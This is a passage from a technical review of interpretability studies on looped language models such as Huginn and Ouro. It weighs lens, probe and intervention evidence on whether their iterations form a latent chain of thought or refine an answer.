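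This calculation shows that uncertainty could explain the MMLU result without any difference in reasoning, though it does not prove that it does. Replies about mathematics contain many predictable tokens, such as numbers copied from the question and equation symbols, whereas a discussion of a moral scenario can continue in many equally good ways. Comparing tokens with the same final uncertainty across subjects would remove much of this effect.

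The KL divergence also includes changes that don't affect the answer. Luo and Yu examined how the scores of the candidate answers changed from one iteration to the next in 2,704 Huginn runs. By their measure, about 45% of the size of these changes came from all the scores rising or falling together, which cannot change the candidates' order. This would happen, for example, if the model became more likely to reply with any letter rather than a sentence.

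If late changes of the answer came from harder thinking, they should tend to correct mistakes. Luo and Yu counted how Huginn's answers changed between an earlier iteration and iteration 32, with 128 questions per test:

| Test | From iteration | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to a different wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 4 | 24 | 7 | 30 |
| MMLU | 8 | 18 | 12 | 26 |
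| MMLU | 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| ARC | 4 | 23 | 27 | 51 |
| ARC | 8 | 21 | 12 | 44 |
| ARC | 16 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

A model that replaces a wrong answer with a random pick from the other three will be right a third of the time. On ARC, 21 of the 65 wrong answers that changed after iteration 8 became right, or 32%. On MMLU, 24 of the 54 that changed after iteration 4 became right, or 44%, so those iterations may have helped somewhat. After iteration 16, Huginn corrected 13 wrong answers across the two tests and changed 16 right answers to wrong ones.

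In this format, Huginn's final accuracy was only 34% on MMLU and 21% on ARC, where guessing gives 25% on both. The table therefore mostly shows how a model behaves when it cannot work out the answer. It keeps switching between answers for many iterations, so a late decision can be a sign of this failure.

Gates trained on ordinary text show a similar pattern. In *AdaPonderLM* (2026), a looped model learned when to stop on each token and gave more iterations to tokens with high prediction error. These include tokens that require difficult inferences, but also names, unusual words and arbitrary phrasing that the model could not predict with any amount of computation.

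The distance maps avoid the problem with the KL rule because they measure the state directly. But a state can keep moving after the choice of token has stopped changing. In all eight models that Olszowiec and colleagues studied, the top prediction became final before the state settled.

Word frequency cannot explain the best-known examples of slow convergence, because "wrong" and "school" are common words. It also cannot explain why the three identical dots at the end of the same message converged differently. Rare words might still converge slowly in a model because they appear less often in its training data.

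Influence from earlier tokens is harder to rule out. In that message, the slow tokens are all in the neighbouring words "really wronged", so one slow token could keep the states of later ones changing and make it look as if the model deliberated over several. Later tokens in Huginn show only a weak tendency to settle later, but this influence could still matter within a phrase. An experimenter could test for it by fixing the keys and values of all earlier tokens at their final values and rerunning the loop for "wrong". If its state still settled slowly, the cause would be the processing of that token, not changes in earlier ones.

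## What can be read from the states between iterations

Distances and step lengths describe how a state moves but not what it represents. A state that settles after ten iterations could have represented a 6 and then a 7 along the way, or a series of increasingly accurate guesses at 7. To distinguish these cases, researchers either decode the state into tokens with a lens or train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a specific piece of information from it.

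### Two ways to turn a state into tokens

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats a hidden state h from the middle of a network as if it were the final one. For Huginn, the formula is

    z = RMSNorm(h) W_U

RMSNorm rescales the state to a standard size, and the matrix W_U then turns the state's 5,280 numbers into 65,536 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers usually report a token's rank by score. The token with the highest score has rank 1, and tokens picked at random have an average rank of about 32,768.

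This leaves out the coda, which Huginn always runs before it makes a prediction. The coda lens puts it back:

    z = RMSNorm(C(RMSNorm(h))) W_U

The coda lens, applied to the state at the end of an iteration, gives the prediction Huginn would make if the loop stopped there. However, the coda contains two transformer layers, which can compute something new. If the coda lens gives a 7, the state may have contained a 7, or it may have contained a 6 and a 1 that the coda added.

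In the problem 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. The ranks below are invented to show what each account of the loop predicts.

| After iteration | "6" in a chain | "7" in a chain | "6" under refinement | "7" under refinement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 800 | 12 | 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 16 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

In a latent chain of thought, the 6 appears first because the loop needs it to compute the 7. Under refinement, both digits rise together because both are plausible answers to a small sum, and the 7 gradually rises above the 6.

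### Decoding Huginn's arithmetic

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, ran this test on Huginn. They asked it 2,000 arithmetic questions, each combining three one-digit numbers, as in (9 + 8) × 2. They used a system message and four worked examples to get the model to give only the final answer, without writing out any steps. With r = 16, each pass went through 68 layers. Huginn answered 19% of the questions correctly.

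A first check of the lenses, on 100 questions, tracked the rank of the token that Huginn eventually predicted. In an ordinary transformer, the logit lens typically shows a rough guess in the early layers that later layers smoothly improve. In Huginn, the rank swung widely within every iteration. With the logit lens, the token ranked well after the first three layers of the recurrent block and badly after the fourth. With the coda lens, it ranked well after the fourth layer and badly after most of the others.

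The top five tokens at the last iteration, in examples from the paper, differ just as much:

| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1 of the block | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Layer 4 of the block | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output feeds both the coda and the next iteration. But even after the loop converges, the states after different layers differ because each layer has its own fixed point, so a single lens may not suit all of them. The swings are therefore little evidence about reasoning steps, since they would continue after convergence.

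Lu and colleagues reasoned that a smooth approach to the final prediction would be strong evidence against a latent chain of thought. The lack of a smooth approach does not show that a latent chain of thought exists, because the jumps are between layers. A fair test of smoothness must compare the same layer across iterations.

For the main test, they therefore used the logit lens only after the third layer and the coda lens only after the fourth. Of the 2,000 questions, they kept the 67 that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were two different single digits. For each question, they tracked the ranks of the intermediate result, the final result and, as a baseline, the word "the".

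The ranks of the intermediate and final digits both improved quickly in the first few iterations, and the final digit stayed ahead. Neither these layers nor the remaining ones showed an early phase in which the intermediate digit stood out alone.

Lu and colleagues also report that the two digits swapped ranks at around iteration 6 "for most examples". This is hard to reconcile with the final result being consistently ahead, unless one statement describes averages and the other describes individual questions. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may be re-evaluating the outcome in light of the intermediate result, and leave the matter to later work.

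Huginn predicts early on that the reply will be a digit, so all the digits would rise in rank together, rather than the "7" staying at rank 800 while the loop computed the 6. A chain would show up only as a change of order, with the 6 ahead at first and the 7 ahead later. A swap from 6 to 7 would be the experiment's best sign of a chain. A swap from 7 to 6 would be puzzling under either account, since the model goes on to answer 7.

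Lu and colleagues find little evidence of a latent chain of thought. They do not rule one out, since it might be "more subtle or distributed than our employed tools can detect", and they recommend intervening on the states as the next step.

### What a missing intermediate result proves

The absence of a 6 is evidence against a chain only if the experiment would have detected a 6 that was present. Several features of the design make that doubtful, and some also make it doubtful that the lenses detected any calculation at all.

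One problem is that the baseline, "The", is an unlikely reply to any sum, so both digits could rise above it as soon as Huginn's hidden state encodes that the reply is a number. In the published examples, the coda lens's top five tokens after iteration 8 are all digits, so half of the ten digits are there whatever the sum is. A better baseline would be a digit that is neither in the question nor an intermediate or final result. If the 6 ranked above such a digit in early iterations, that would suggest an intermediate result even if the 7 already ranked higher.

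The study kept only correct answers so that there would be a successful calculation to find. But a model that gets 19% of such sums right may get some of them right by luck, particularly when the answer has a single digit. The four worked examples in this part of the study had the answers 7, 6, 7 and 5, so a model that tended to output those digits would sometimes be right without calculating anything.

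Averaging can also hide a sequence. If the 6 appeared at iteration 2 on some questions and at iteration 5 on others, and the 7 always followed one iteration later, the average curves would overlap for much of the run. Average ranks are also sensitive to a few bad cases. A token with rank 1 on 60 questions and rank 5,000 on the other seven questions has an average rank of 523.

The sums may also be so easy that a single iteration computes both results or retrieves a memorized answer, and then the lens would show both digits at once. This would still count against the claim that successive iterations carry out successive steps, but only for sums this small.

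Even in ordinary transformers, an intermediate result does not reliably become readable before the answer that depends on it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined questions that require chaining several facts. The final answer was often decodable at the prompt's last token by the same layer at which the intermediate entities became decodable at the question's subject token, or by an earlier one. The order in which results become readable therefore does not reliably show the order in which a model computes them.

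The lenses also decoded only the state at the last position in the prompt. In (5 + 1) + 1, the state at the "1" inside the brackets can already contain the 6, and attention can copy it to later positions. The last position might receive the 6 only during the operation that turns it into a 7.

Finally, a lens can find only what the state expresses as vocabulary tokens. Some evidence suggests that the logit lens would find intermediate results if Huginn stored them this way. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applied it to a three-layer model of the CODI type, which learns to replace written reasoning with a few hidden steps. In one task, the model needed an intermediate value s₂ to compute s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1 (mod 50). The logit lens gave the correct s₂ an average probability of 36% to 71% across the six hidden steps. But CODI models learn from written reasoning, which may keep their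 hidden steps close to tokens. Nothing in Huginn's training would tie its intermediate states to the wording of a solution.

Trained probes can recover information in other forms, but they also miss some. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), small looped networks learned to follow a chain of eight links, and the researchers trained probes to recover each stop. A network with two layers and sixteen iterations advanced about one link per iteration in two of three training runs. In the third run, the network reached the answer by iteration 10, but the probes never recovered stops 2 to 7. Either the network stored them in a form that the probes missed, or it had learned to reach the answer without them.

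### A digit that is present but hard to find

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) measured how badly a probe can fail on something known to be there, using the simplest possible value, a digit copied from the question. He made ten versions of each word problem that differed only in the last digit of one number, so any difference between the ten states at the end of the prompt must come from that digit.

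Merin then trained two probes to predict the digit from the state at the last prompt token. The first used the unmodified state, as most studies do. For the second, he subtracted the average state across the ten versions, which removes everything the versions share. He tested both on kinds of problem that were not in their training data. In Ouro-1.4B, the first probe was right 15% to 23% of the time and the second 92% to 97%, compared with 10% for guessing.

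The digit was therefore present throughout the loop, though the ordinary probe barely detected it. More data helped somewhat, but even with 5,249 training questions the probe reached only 36% accuracy. The digit's contribution to the state is small compared with the differences between word problems.

This result does not apply directly to the experiment on Huginn. When prompts differed only in their numbers, as bare additions do, Merin's ordinary probe recovered both numbers 96% to 100% of the time. The questions Lu and colleagues used are almost that uniform, so a trained probe might do much better on them than the lenses did. Nobody seems to have published such a test of Huginn's intermediate results, though it would need no new model and few new prompts.

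On small sums, Huginn doesn't seem to form the kind of chain that the phrase "latent chain of thought" naturally suggests, in which the intermediate result appears at the last position, in a form close to its own token, and clearly before the answer. The null result doesn't exclude a chain that stores its results elsewhere or in another form.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that a network represents the same content in the same way at every depth. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 for ordinary transformers, drops this assumption by first converting a state into the form it would have later in the network. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) adapted it to Huginn at 16 iterations and to Ouro-2.6B.

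To build the lens, they chose an earlier state h_v and a later target state h_t. They averaged the Jacobian, the matrix of how small changes in h_v affect h_t, over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, multiplied the earlier state by the average, and decoded the result with the usual vocabulary matrix:

    J = average of ∂h_t/∂h_v
    z = unembed(J h_v)

Suppose that states have only two coordinates, that the logit for "Tokyo" depends only on the second coordinate, and that the layers in between rotate every state 90 degrees counterclockwise. The earlier state (3, 0) then leads to "Tokyo", but the logit lens doesn't show this because the second coordinate is still zero. The Jacobian is the same rotation, so applying it to (3, 0) gives (0, 3), and "Tokyo" becomes readable.

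Averaging over passages limits what a Jacobian lens can show. If a change to the state had one effect on half the passages and the opposite effect on the other half, the average would be zero and the lens would show nothing. Something similar happens over many iterations of Huginn's loop, where the effect of a change depends heavily on the text, so a Jacobian lens for Huginn works only within one or two iterations of its target. Wang and Reid therefore built a family of lenses, with a target at the end of every iteration.

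They gave Huginn the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is". "Tokyo" ranked first at iterations 2 and 3 through the lens aimed at iteration 4, at iteration 7 through the lens aimed at iteration 8, at iterations 10 and 11 through the lens aimed at iteration 12, and at iterations 14 and 15 through the lens aimed at the end of the network. Huginn thus has the answer by iteration 2 or 3, and the answer stays readable through all sixteen iterations. Their interventions indicate that the loop keeps recomputing the answer from the injected prompt instead of storing it.

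However, the ranks above are for "Tokyo", the final answer. They do not show when, or whether, the intermediate result, Japan, became readable. An answer that appears early and then stays is consistent with iterations that refine an answer. It is also consistent with a chain of reasoning steps that finishes within three iterations, after the state has been through up to 14 layers. In that case, the other thirteen iterations have no further steps to take on this question.

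In a second prompt, about the currency of the country home to the Eiffel Tower, "French" became readable by iteration 3. This result is harder to classify because "French" could stand for the country, making it an intermediate result, or be the first word of "French franc", making it the beginning of an answer. Wang and Reid count it as an answer and take its slightly later appearance as a sign that answers to harder questions settle in later iterations.

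### The riddle Huginn gets wrong

The clearest search for an intermediate result used a riddle about the currency of "the boot-shaped country" before 2002. To answer, a model has to identify Italy, which the prompt does not name. Huginn's answer was the euro.

For this test, Wang and Reid wrote each state as a sum of up to 25 directions, each belonging to one token, and counted a token whenever its direction had substantial weight. Across all 67 layer applications they examined and all positions in the text, Italy and related words such as "Italian" and "lire" appeared only 5 times. Less strict settings raised the count to 9 at most. They conclude that the country never became available to the rest of the computation, and that the model therefore followed the obvious association between 2002, currency and the euro.

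This explains the mistake, but it is weak evidence about how Huginn reasons when it succeeds. If the model failed to identify the country, there was no intermediate result to find, whether its iterations normally form a chain or refine an answer. Japan, in the sushi question, would be a better intermediate result to look for.

Ouro-2.6B solved the riddle, answering "the Italian lira". The count for "Italy" rose from 177 in the first iteration to 390 in the fourth, while the count for "euro" peaked at 259 in the second and then fell to 188. The model seems to have moved from a tempting wrong answer towards the fact it needed, although the counts cover the reply as well as the question, so some of the rise for "Italy" could come from positions where the model had already written "Italian".

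A version of the riddle that stops just before the answer avoids this problem. In Ouro's first iteration, the lens showed only words related to boots and other footwear. "Italy" appeared in the second iteration and remained in the third and fourth. "Italy" is an intermediate result, and it appears after the words for the riddle's literal wording, as expected if the model solves the riddle in a chain of steps.

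It falls short of a chain across iterations because later iterations do not seem to get the concept of Italy from the second. Wang and Reid tried to carry the concept from one iteration to the next with the averaged Jacobian, but it disappeared at the boundary even though both iterations contained it. They infer that each iteration computes it again. Ouro has 48 layers per iteration, which is plenty for this, and we would expect every iteration to rebuild the result if the process is refinement.

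When Ouro added 47 and 38, the state at the end of the second iteration decoded to "eighty", while the full answer, 85, did not settle in the middle layers until the fourth. "Eighty" is better described as a rough version of the final answer than as a first step that leaves out the ones, because the tens alone add up to seventy and "eighty" already includes the ten carried over from 7 + 8.

### Where the Jacobian lens is blind

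The Jacobian measures how a state influences a later one. Content that doesn't influence the next token adds nothing to the Jacobian, so the lens can't show it even if the state holds it. Wang and Reid point out that their method cannot distinguish "not held" from "held but idle". This is a serious gap when searching for reasoning steps. A 6 held in the state for two iterations before the loop uses it would be idle for that time, so it might be invisible just when a chain would need to store it.

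The lens also works only for concepts that fit into a single token, and it doesn't capture most of the state. When Wang and Reid described Huginn's states with 50 token directions instead of 25, those directions accounted for 10% of the variance. The share was 22% for Ouro and 4% for an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B. Much of the remaining 90% in Huginn may have nothing to do with reasoning, but nobody can currently rule out that it includes intermediate results.

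Apparent changes across iterations can come from the lenses used to read the states. When lenses were aimed only at iterations 4, 8, 12 and the end of the network, concepts seemed to accumulate in Huginn as the loop went on. This happened because later states were closer to the target of the lens that read them, and the effect disappeared when every iteration had its own lens. In a prompt about what the largest land animal eats, the number of readable concepts rose in the first few iterations, then stayed roughly level until the coda, where it more than doubled.

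Wang and Reid also tried the plain logit lens on eight chat prompts. From the fourth iteration to the last, its top token matched the token Huginn went on to write at 15% to 25% of positions, compared with 63% after the coda. So Huginn's states contain some information about the coming token at nearly every iteration. Wang and Reid suggest that this is because Huginn was trained with a random number of iterations, so the same output layers had to work with states from many depths.

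In their data, the probability of the right token peaked after the fourth layer of each iteration, the same layer where Lu and colleagues got nonsense from the same lens. The two studies used different prompts, and Lu and colleagues looked only at the position before a numerical answer. Perhaps the fourth layer's output is closer to token form for ordinary words than for numbers. Until someone runs both analyses on the same prompts, it is risky to draw conclusions from logit lens results, positive or negative, at any one layer of Huginn.

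### Representations that get better

Probes can track how useful a state is for a task without identifying individual steps. To do this on ARC-Easy, the easier set of ARC science questions, Blayney and colleagues appended each answer option to its question, ran the text through the frozen model and averaged the states over all tokens. A linear probe scored each average, and they took the highest-scoring option as the probe's answer. They trained a separate probe for each layer of each iteration.

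In Huginn, the probes' accuracy rose sharply over about the first ten iterations and then levelled off. At the rate *FlyingStart* reports, only about 6% of the distance to the final state is left by then, so the probes stop improving at roughly the point where the state stops moving. Blayney and colleagues describe this as iterative refinement of concepts. The experiment measures a gradually better representation of the text. It could not have detected an intermediate step, because the probes learned only to separate right options from wrong ones.

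Each iteration had its own probe, so the curve also can't show whether later iterations improve the same representation or replace it with a new one. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, addressed this question for Ouro by training a probe to pick the best of several finished answers. Using the states after layer 8, the probe picked correctly 40% of the time in the first iteration, 56% in the second and 63% in the third, compared with 28% by chance.

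A probe trained on the fourth iteration did almost as well on the first iteration as a probe trained on the first, scoring at most 0.05 lower. The first iteration apparently contains a weak version of the same signal, which later iterations strengthen. This is closer to refinement than to a series of different operations, at least for information about answer quality. Kirin also found that the signal became easier to read over Huginn's first eight iterations.

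In BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, the write-up of a 30-hour research sprint, von Busch (2026) used the coda lens to follow individual answers in Huginn over 32 iterations. Asked for 732 + 359, the model correctly wrote 1091. When it was about to write the third digit, its top prediction was "0" up to iteration 22 and "9" from iteration 23, so stopping after 16 iterations would have produced a wrong answer. That is an unusually late change, given that Olszowiec and colleagues found 90% of answer tokens decided by iteration 11, though their runs ended at iteration 16.

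The lens shows one digit of the answer changing from wrong to right, which Von Busch describes as a progression in the model's reasoning. But if the loop had been adding the columns and waiting for the carry from 2 + 9, the early prediction should have been 8, the sum of the tens digits 3 and 5. It was 0, which is not a partial result of this sum but does repeat the digit the model had just written. In a logic puzzle, the lens showed probability moving towards the correct "False" but did not show the intermediate facts. For another sum, it showed the word "adding", which names the operation but gives no value.

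The representation may also improve in jumps. In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) trained probes on Huginn's states at successive iterations and fitted an S-shaped curve to the probes' accuracy. The curve's steepness parameter β averaged 235, compared with 111 when he probed by depth. He interprets high values as abrupt transitions, which one might expect if an iteration completed a step.

The tasks give little support to that interpretation. They involved grammatical agreement, types of named entity and the syntactic role of words, so the transitions show when probes can read these features, not when the model completes a step in a solution. Some of the abruptness also comes from Huginn's design. Its state begins as random noise and receives the prompt in the first iteration, so probe accuracy should jump from chance at the start of the loop however the model reasons.

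The numbers are also fragile. The fits cap the steepness, β, at 300, and Huginn reached 299.9 on the task with the largest contrast. By Rahbar's formula, the curve takes 4.39/β units to rise from 10% to 90%, or about 0.02 units at β = 235. That is roughly one iteration or less, whether the unit is an iteration or the whole run. Probes that take one reading per iteration can't measure differences in steepness beyond that point. A shuffled-label control, which tests whether such curves arise by chance, covered the other eleven models but not Huginn, because the computation hit its time limit.

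### When a probe does find something

Even if a probe finds an intermediate result in the hidden states, the model might not use it, or the probe might be computing it from other information in those states. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, decoded several task variables from the recurrent states of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent network for puzzles such as Sudoku. However, removing the directions that the probes relied on had about the same effect as removing random ones.

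Merin showed in an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-7B, that probing can find an intermediate result in a place where the model does not use it. He asked the model for the capital of the country in which a given city lies. From layer 12 onwards, the country could be read from the state at the last token of the prompt 92% to 100% of the time. But replacing that whole state with the one from a prompt about another country did not change the answer at any layer he tried up to layer 20. The same replacement at the city's name, in an early layer, changed the answer to the other country's capital in more than 80% of cases.

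A probe can also succeed by combining inputs itself. If a state contains copies of *a* and *b*, a flexible enough probe can learn to compute their sum, whether or not the model added them. Merin designed a test to rule this out and applied it to Ouro-1.4B, using word problems with the answer *a* + *b* − *c*. Someone has *a* stickers, receives *b* more and then uses *c*. The model writes only the result, so the intermediate sum *a* + *b* never appears in the text.

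He first measured how accurately a probe could predict the sum from copies of the three numbers alone, and counted only accuracy above that baseline. The sum was not readable before Ouro began its answer. After Ouro had written the first digit, the probe's accuracy at the end of the fourth iteration was 21 percentage points above the baseline.

States that mix numbers in some general way might make many combinations readable, including a + b. Merin therefore wrote a second version of each problem in which someone takes the b stickers away, so that the intermediate value is a − b. If Ouro computes the value it needs, the state should contain more of a + b in the first version and more of a − b in the second. He removed the copies and the answer from the states and measured how much of the remaining variation each combination explained:

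| Problem | a + b | a − b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a + b − c | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| a − b − c | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The state follows the operation by a larger margin than in any of Merin's simulations of general mixing, but the effect is tiny and could have another explanation. The answer is a + b − c, so adding c back gives a + b. No probe can therefore distinguish a state that combines the finished answer with c from one that holds the intermediate sum.

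To test whether Ouro uses the sum, Merin also replaced the part of the state that holds it with the same part from another problem, at the end of each of the first three iterations. This changed the digit that Ouro wrote to match the other problem in about 4% of cases. Replacing a random part of the state did so in 0.3% of cases, and replacing the part that holds the answer did so in 91%.

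## What happens when the state or the input is altered mid-loop

A lens or a probe can show that a state contains a concept, but not that the rest of the computation uses it. To test whether it does, an experimenter changes the state partway through, lets the loop continue and checks whether the output changes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls this activation patching. It distinguishes versions by whether the original vector is replaced with the vector from a run on another input, an average over many inputs, zeros, or the vector from a run on a noisy copy of the input.

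The choice of replacement vector matters because a vector from another run is one the model produces, while a vector of zeros usually is not. If zeros ruin the output, the output may have depended on the original vector, or the later layers may have failed because the new one was unfamiliar. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) raises a similar doubt about experiments that corrupt an input with noise and then restore single states. A restored state may help only because it makes the input look more normal.

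In Huginn, an experimenter can also change the injected prompt e and leave the state alone. Wang and Reid tried both kinds of intervention, running Huginn for 16 iterations.

### Weakening and swapping the injected prompt

On the sushi question, "Tokyo" was readable in Huginn's states with the Jacobian lens from iteration 2 or 3 until the end. The state might store the answer once the loop has computed it, or the loop might recompute it at each iteration. If the state stores it, changing the injected prompt late in the loop should have little effect on the answer.

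Wang and Reid first multiplied e by a factor α from iteration k onwards. With α at 0.75, 7 or 8 of their 8 prompts kept the next token that Huginn normally predicts. With α at 0.25 or less, none did, wherever the weakening began. Even weakening e for only the last four iterations changed the prediction, though the answer should have been in the state long before then.

They also removed the prompt completely from iteration 8 onwards and used the lens to track the answer's rank. The median rank was 11 up to iteration 7, as in an undisturbed run. It worsened to 2,749 at iteration 8 and then to about 40,000, no better than a random token's.

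This result has a weakness, because Huginn's training never included faint prompts. In a purely linear loop, weakening the prompt to a quarter would shrink the fixed point to a quarter of its length without changing its direction, so the answer would stay the same. But Huginn rescales its state at every iteration, so the state stays at full size while the prompt is faint, and the layers receive a mixture of the two that never occurred in training. Even a model that did store its answers could fail on such a mixture. The lens may also be inaccurate on these states, because Wang and Reid fitted it to ordinary ones.

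Their second experiment avoids most of this problem. They took three pairs of prompts, with the prompts in each pair equal in length and differing in one word, and replaced the injected encoding of one prompt with that of the other from iteration k onwards. They tested both directions and several values of k, for a total of 30 configurations. In every one, Huginn's output changed to the correct continuation for the new prompt, even when the swap came at iteration 12. The old answer lost its high rank within about two iterations, and the new one came close to rank 1 within about four.

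The encoding is a normal output of Huginn's prelude, and the state comes from a normal run. They do not belong together, but every run in Huginn's training began with random noise, so the loop was trained to move from a state unrelated to the prompt. The flips are also hard to dismiss as a breakdown, since a broken model would not give the right answer to the new prompt 30 times.

Wang and Reid conclude that Huginn's loop continuously recomputes the state's content from the injected prompt and retains information for about two iterations, so the state does not act as a memory buffer.

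The swap supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. It shows that the model's answer follows the prompt when prompt and state disagree. But a stored answer might last for a long time if the prompt didn't contradict it, and in the swap the prompt always does. The evidence that an answer fades without a contradicting prompt comes from the weakened prompts, to which the objection about training applies. A useful third experiment would inject the average encoding of many prompts, which would be closer to a normal input than a weakened prompt is and would not favour any particular new answer.

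All 30 configurations use the same three pairs, so the sample is also smaller than it looks. Even if the two directions of each pair counted as independent, six successes out of six would be compatible with a true success rate of about 61%. The result of 0 out of 8 is compatible with up to 31% of prompts surviving a weakened injection. The effects are large and point the same way, so the direction of the result is probably right for simple factual prompts. The figure of two iterations is much less certain for other kinds of text.

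### Changing one concept in the state

In the other experiments, Wang and Reid left the prompt unchanged and edited the state. The Jacobian lens assigns each vocabulary token the direction in the state that most raises that token's score later on. To replace one concept with another, they moved the state's component along the first concept's direction to the second's. They made the edit at every position in the text and throughout the range of layers where the lens works. In Huginn, whose lenses reach back only an iteration or two, they edited three separate windows ending at iterations 8, 12 and 16. In Ouro-2.6B, they edited the middle layers of iterations 2, 3 and 4.

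The table gives the number of successes. In the last two rows, the numbers in brackets are how many questions each model answered correctly without any edit.

| Edit | Huginn | Ouro-2.6B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the concept the model is about to name; the new one enters the top five | 124 of 126 | 106 of 133 |
| Insert a concept the model was not computing, then ask what it is thinking of | 0 of 97 | first choice in 31% |
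| Replace a concept on which the answer depends; the answer changes to match | 25 of 192 (28 of 64) | 73 of 192 (42 of 64) |
| Replace the intermediate concept in a two-step question | 5 of 90 (25 of 90) | 26 of 90 (43 of 90) |

Huginn's 98% in the first row provides little information about reasoning, because the edit replaces a word that the model has already chosen, close to the point where the coda turns the state into a prediction. The result does confirm that the lens directions represent what they appear to represent, which is necessary for interpreting the other rows.

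The second row shows nearly the opposite result. No inserted concept reached rank 100 in Huginn, although the strongest insertions improved the median rank from 40,666 to 16,258. With "lightning", for example, the rank in Huginn went from 15,969 to 3,755 at the weakest setting and then hardly moved, ending at 3,151. In Ouro it improved steadily from 7,524 to 8. Wang and Reid attribute the difference to Ouro's loss on intermediate predictions. Their third model, an ordinary transformer with 27 billion parameters, also failed this test, so size alone does not explain the difference. But Huginn and Ouro differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

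The two-step questions in the last row, where an intermediate 7 is replaced with an 8, come closest to the decisive test. The replacement succeeded on only 5 of 90 questions in Huginn. This is weaker evidence against a chain than the low rate suggests, because Huginn answered only 25 of the questions correctly without the replacement, and where it cannot do the two steps, there is no intermediate concept to replace. Even if all five successes came from those 25 questions, the rate would be only 20%, compared with at most 60% for Ouro by the same calculation. Huginn therefore looks less steerable than Ouro, though the number of usable questions is small.

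Doubling the strength of the edit reduced the successes in the third row from 25 to 2 for Huginn and from 73 to 14 for Ouro. An edit can therefore fail because it was too strong.

A successful intervention can also mislead, as Merin found with an ordinary transformer on two-step sums. Replacing the part of the state that seemed to hold the intermediate result changed the final answer in 28% to 35% of pairs, but much of that part overlapped with a digit copied from the question. When he excluded the overlap, the figure fell to between 1% and 3%. Wang and Reid checked that removing the direction of an unrelated word had no effect, but this check doesn't rule out an overlap with related content.

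### When an edit stops mattering

The timing of the edits is more informative than the overall success rates. In Huginn, editing only the last window gave the same 25 successes as editing all three, while editing only the window that ends at iteration 12 gave 5. Wang and Reid attribute this to the short reach of their lenses, but each window had its own lens, so the directions should have been valid where they were used. A simpler explanation is that, after the earlier edit, the loop had four iterations left to restore the original concept from the prompt.

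Their ablations, which remove content without replacing it, support this. They used questions that each model had answered correctly, and removed either the direction of one concept in the question or the ten token directions that best described each state.

| What they removed, and where | Huginn: answers kept | Ouro-2.6B: answers kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One concept, everywhere | 17 of 28 | 30 of 42 |
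| One concept, early only | 28 of 28 | 42 of 42 |
| Ten directions, everywhere | 1 of 28 | 0 of 42 |
| Ten directions, early only | 27 of 28 | 6 of 42 |
| Ten random directions, everywhere | 26 of 28 | 37 of 42 |

"Early" means the window ending at iteration 12 in Huginn and the second iteration in Ouro. Removing one concept early did no harm in either model. Ouro does not receive the prompt again at each iteration, so it must have rebuilt the concept from the rest of the question, which was still in its states. When the removal was wider, Ouro mostly could not recover, although it had two iterations (96 layers) left. Huginn recovered within about 16 layers in all but one case.

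We would expect this contrast if Huginn rebuilds its content from the prompt and Ouro has to rebuild it from damaged states. Part of the objection to the weakened prompts also doesn't apply here, because the injected prompt was intact and only the state was unusual. The main limitation is that ten directions are a small part of a 5,280-dimensional state, so Huginn may have repaired the damage partly from the rest of the state.

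Ouro also tended to undo replacements. An edit in iteration 2 alone changed the answer in 21% of trials, compared with 38% for edits in all of iterations 2 to 4. In the failed trials, the new answer's median rank fell from 7 after iteration 2 to 44 after iteration 4, while the original answer returned to first place. Edits in iteration 4 alone failed even though no later iteration could undo them, because the original answer was already so strong that the new one reached only rank 11.

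### Noise in the starting state

Olszowiec and colleagues damaged the state more crudely, by adding random noise before the first iteration, and compared the model's written answer with its answer in a clean run. The table gives results for the strongest noise they tried on the re-read loops and for the noise level at which Ouro-2.6B collapsed. Noise of strength 4 is a vector four times as long as the state it is added to.

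| Model | Noise strength | Word overlap with clean answer | Broken answers, clean → noisy | Fluent, on-topic answers, clean → noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huginn | 50 | 0.63 | 10% → 10% | 63% → 63% |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 50 | 0.77 | 36% → 36% | 44% → 44% |
| Parcae | 50 | 0.39 | 52% → 59% | 35% → 29% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 4 | 0.00 | 3% → 88% | 79% → 0% |

Parcae and the retrofitted model often repeat themselves even without noise, which explains their high rates of broken answers. Ouro's answers were still intact at noise strength 1, but all five carry loops in the study collapsed at strength 4. Some of their output was fluent text about mathematics or programming with no connection to the question, a failure that Olszowiec and colleagues call "prompt amnesia".

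The difference between 50 and 4 exaggerates how much better re-read loops repair damage. Re-read loops already start from random noise, so adding more only increases the magnitude of the starting state, and Huginn's rescaling should remove the excess after one iteration. In a carry loop, noise with four times the state's magnitude overwhelms the only copy of the prompt. Olszowiec and colleagues say the robustness of re-read loops is expected, given how they are trained.

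The experiment also doesn't test damage in the middle of a run. Dau and colleagues provide better evidence on this. They added a small amount of noise to Huginn's state partway through and found that the noise faded.

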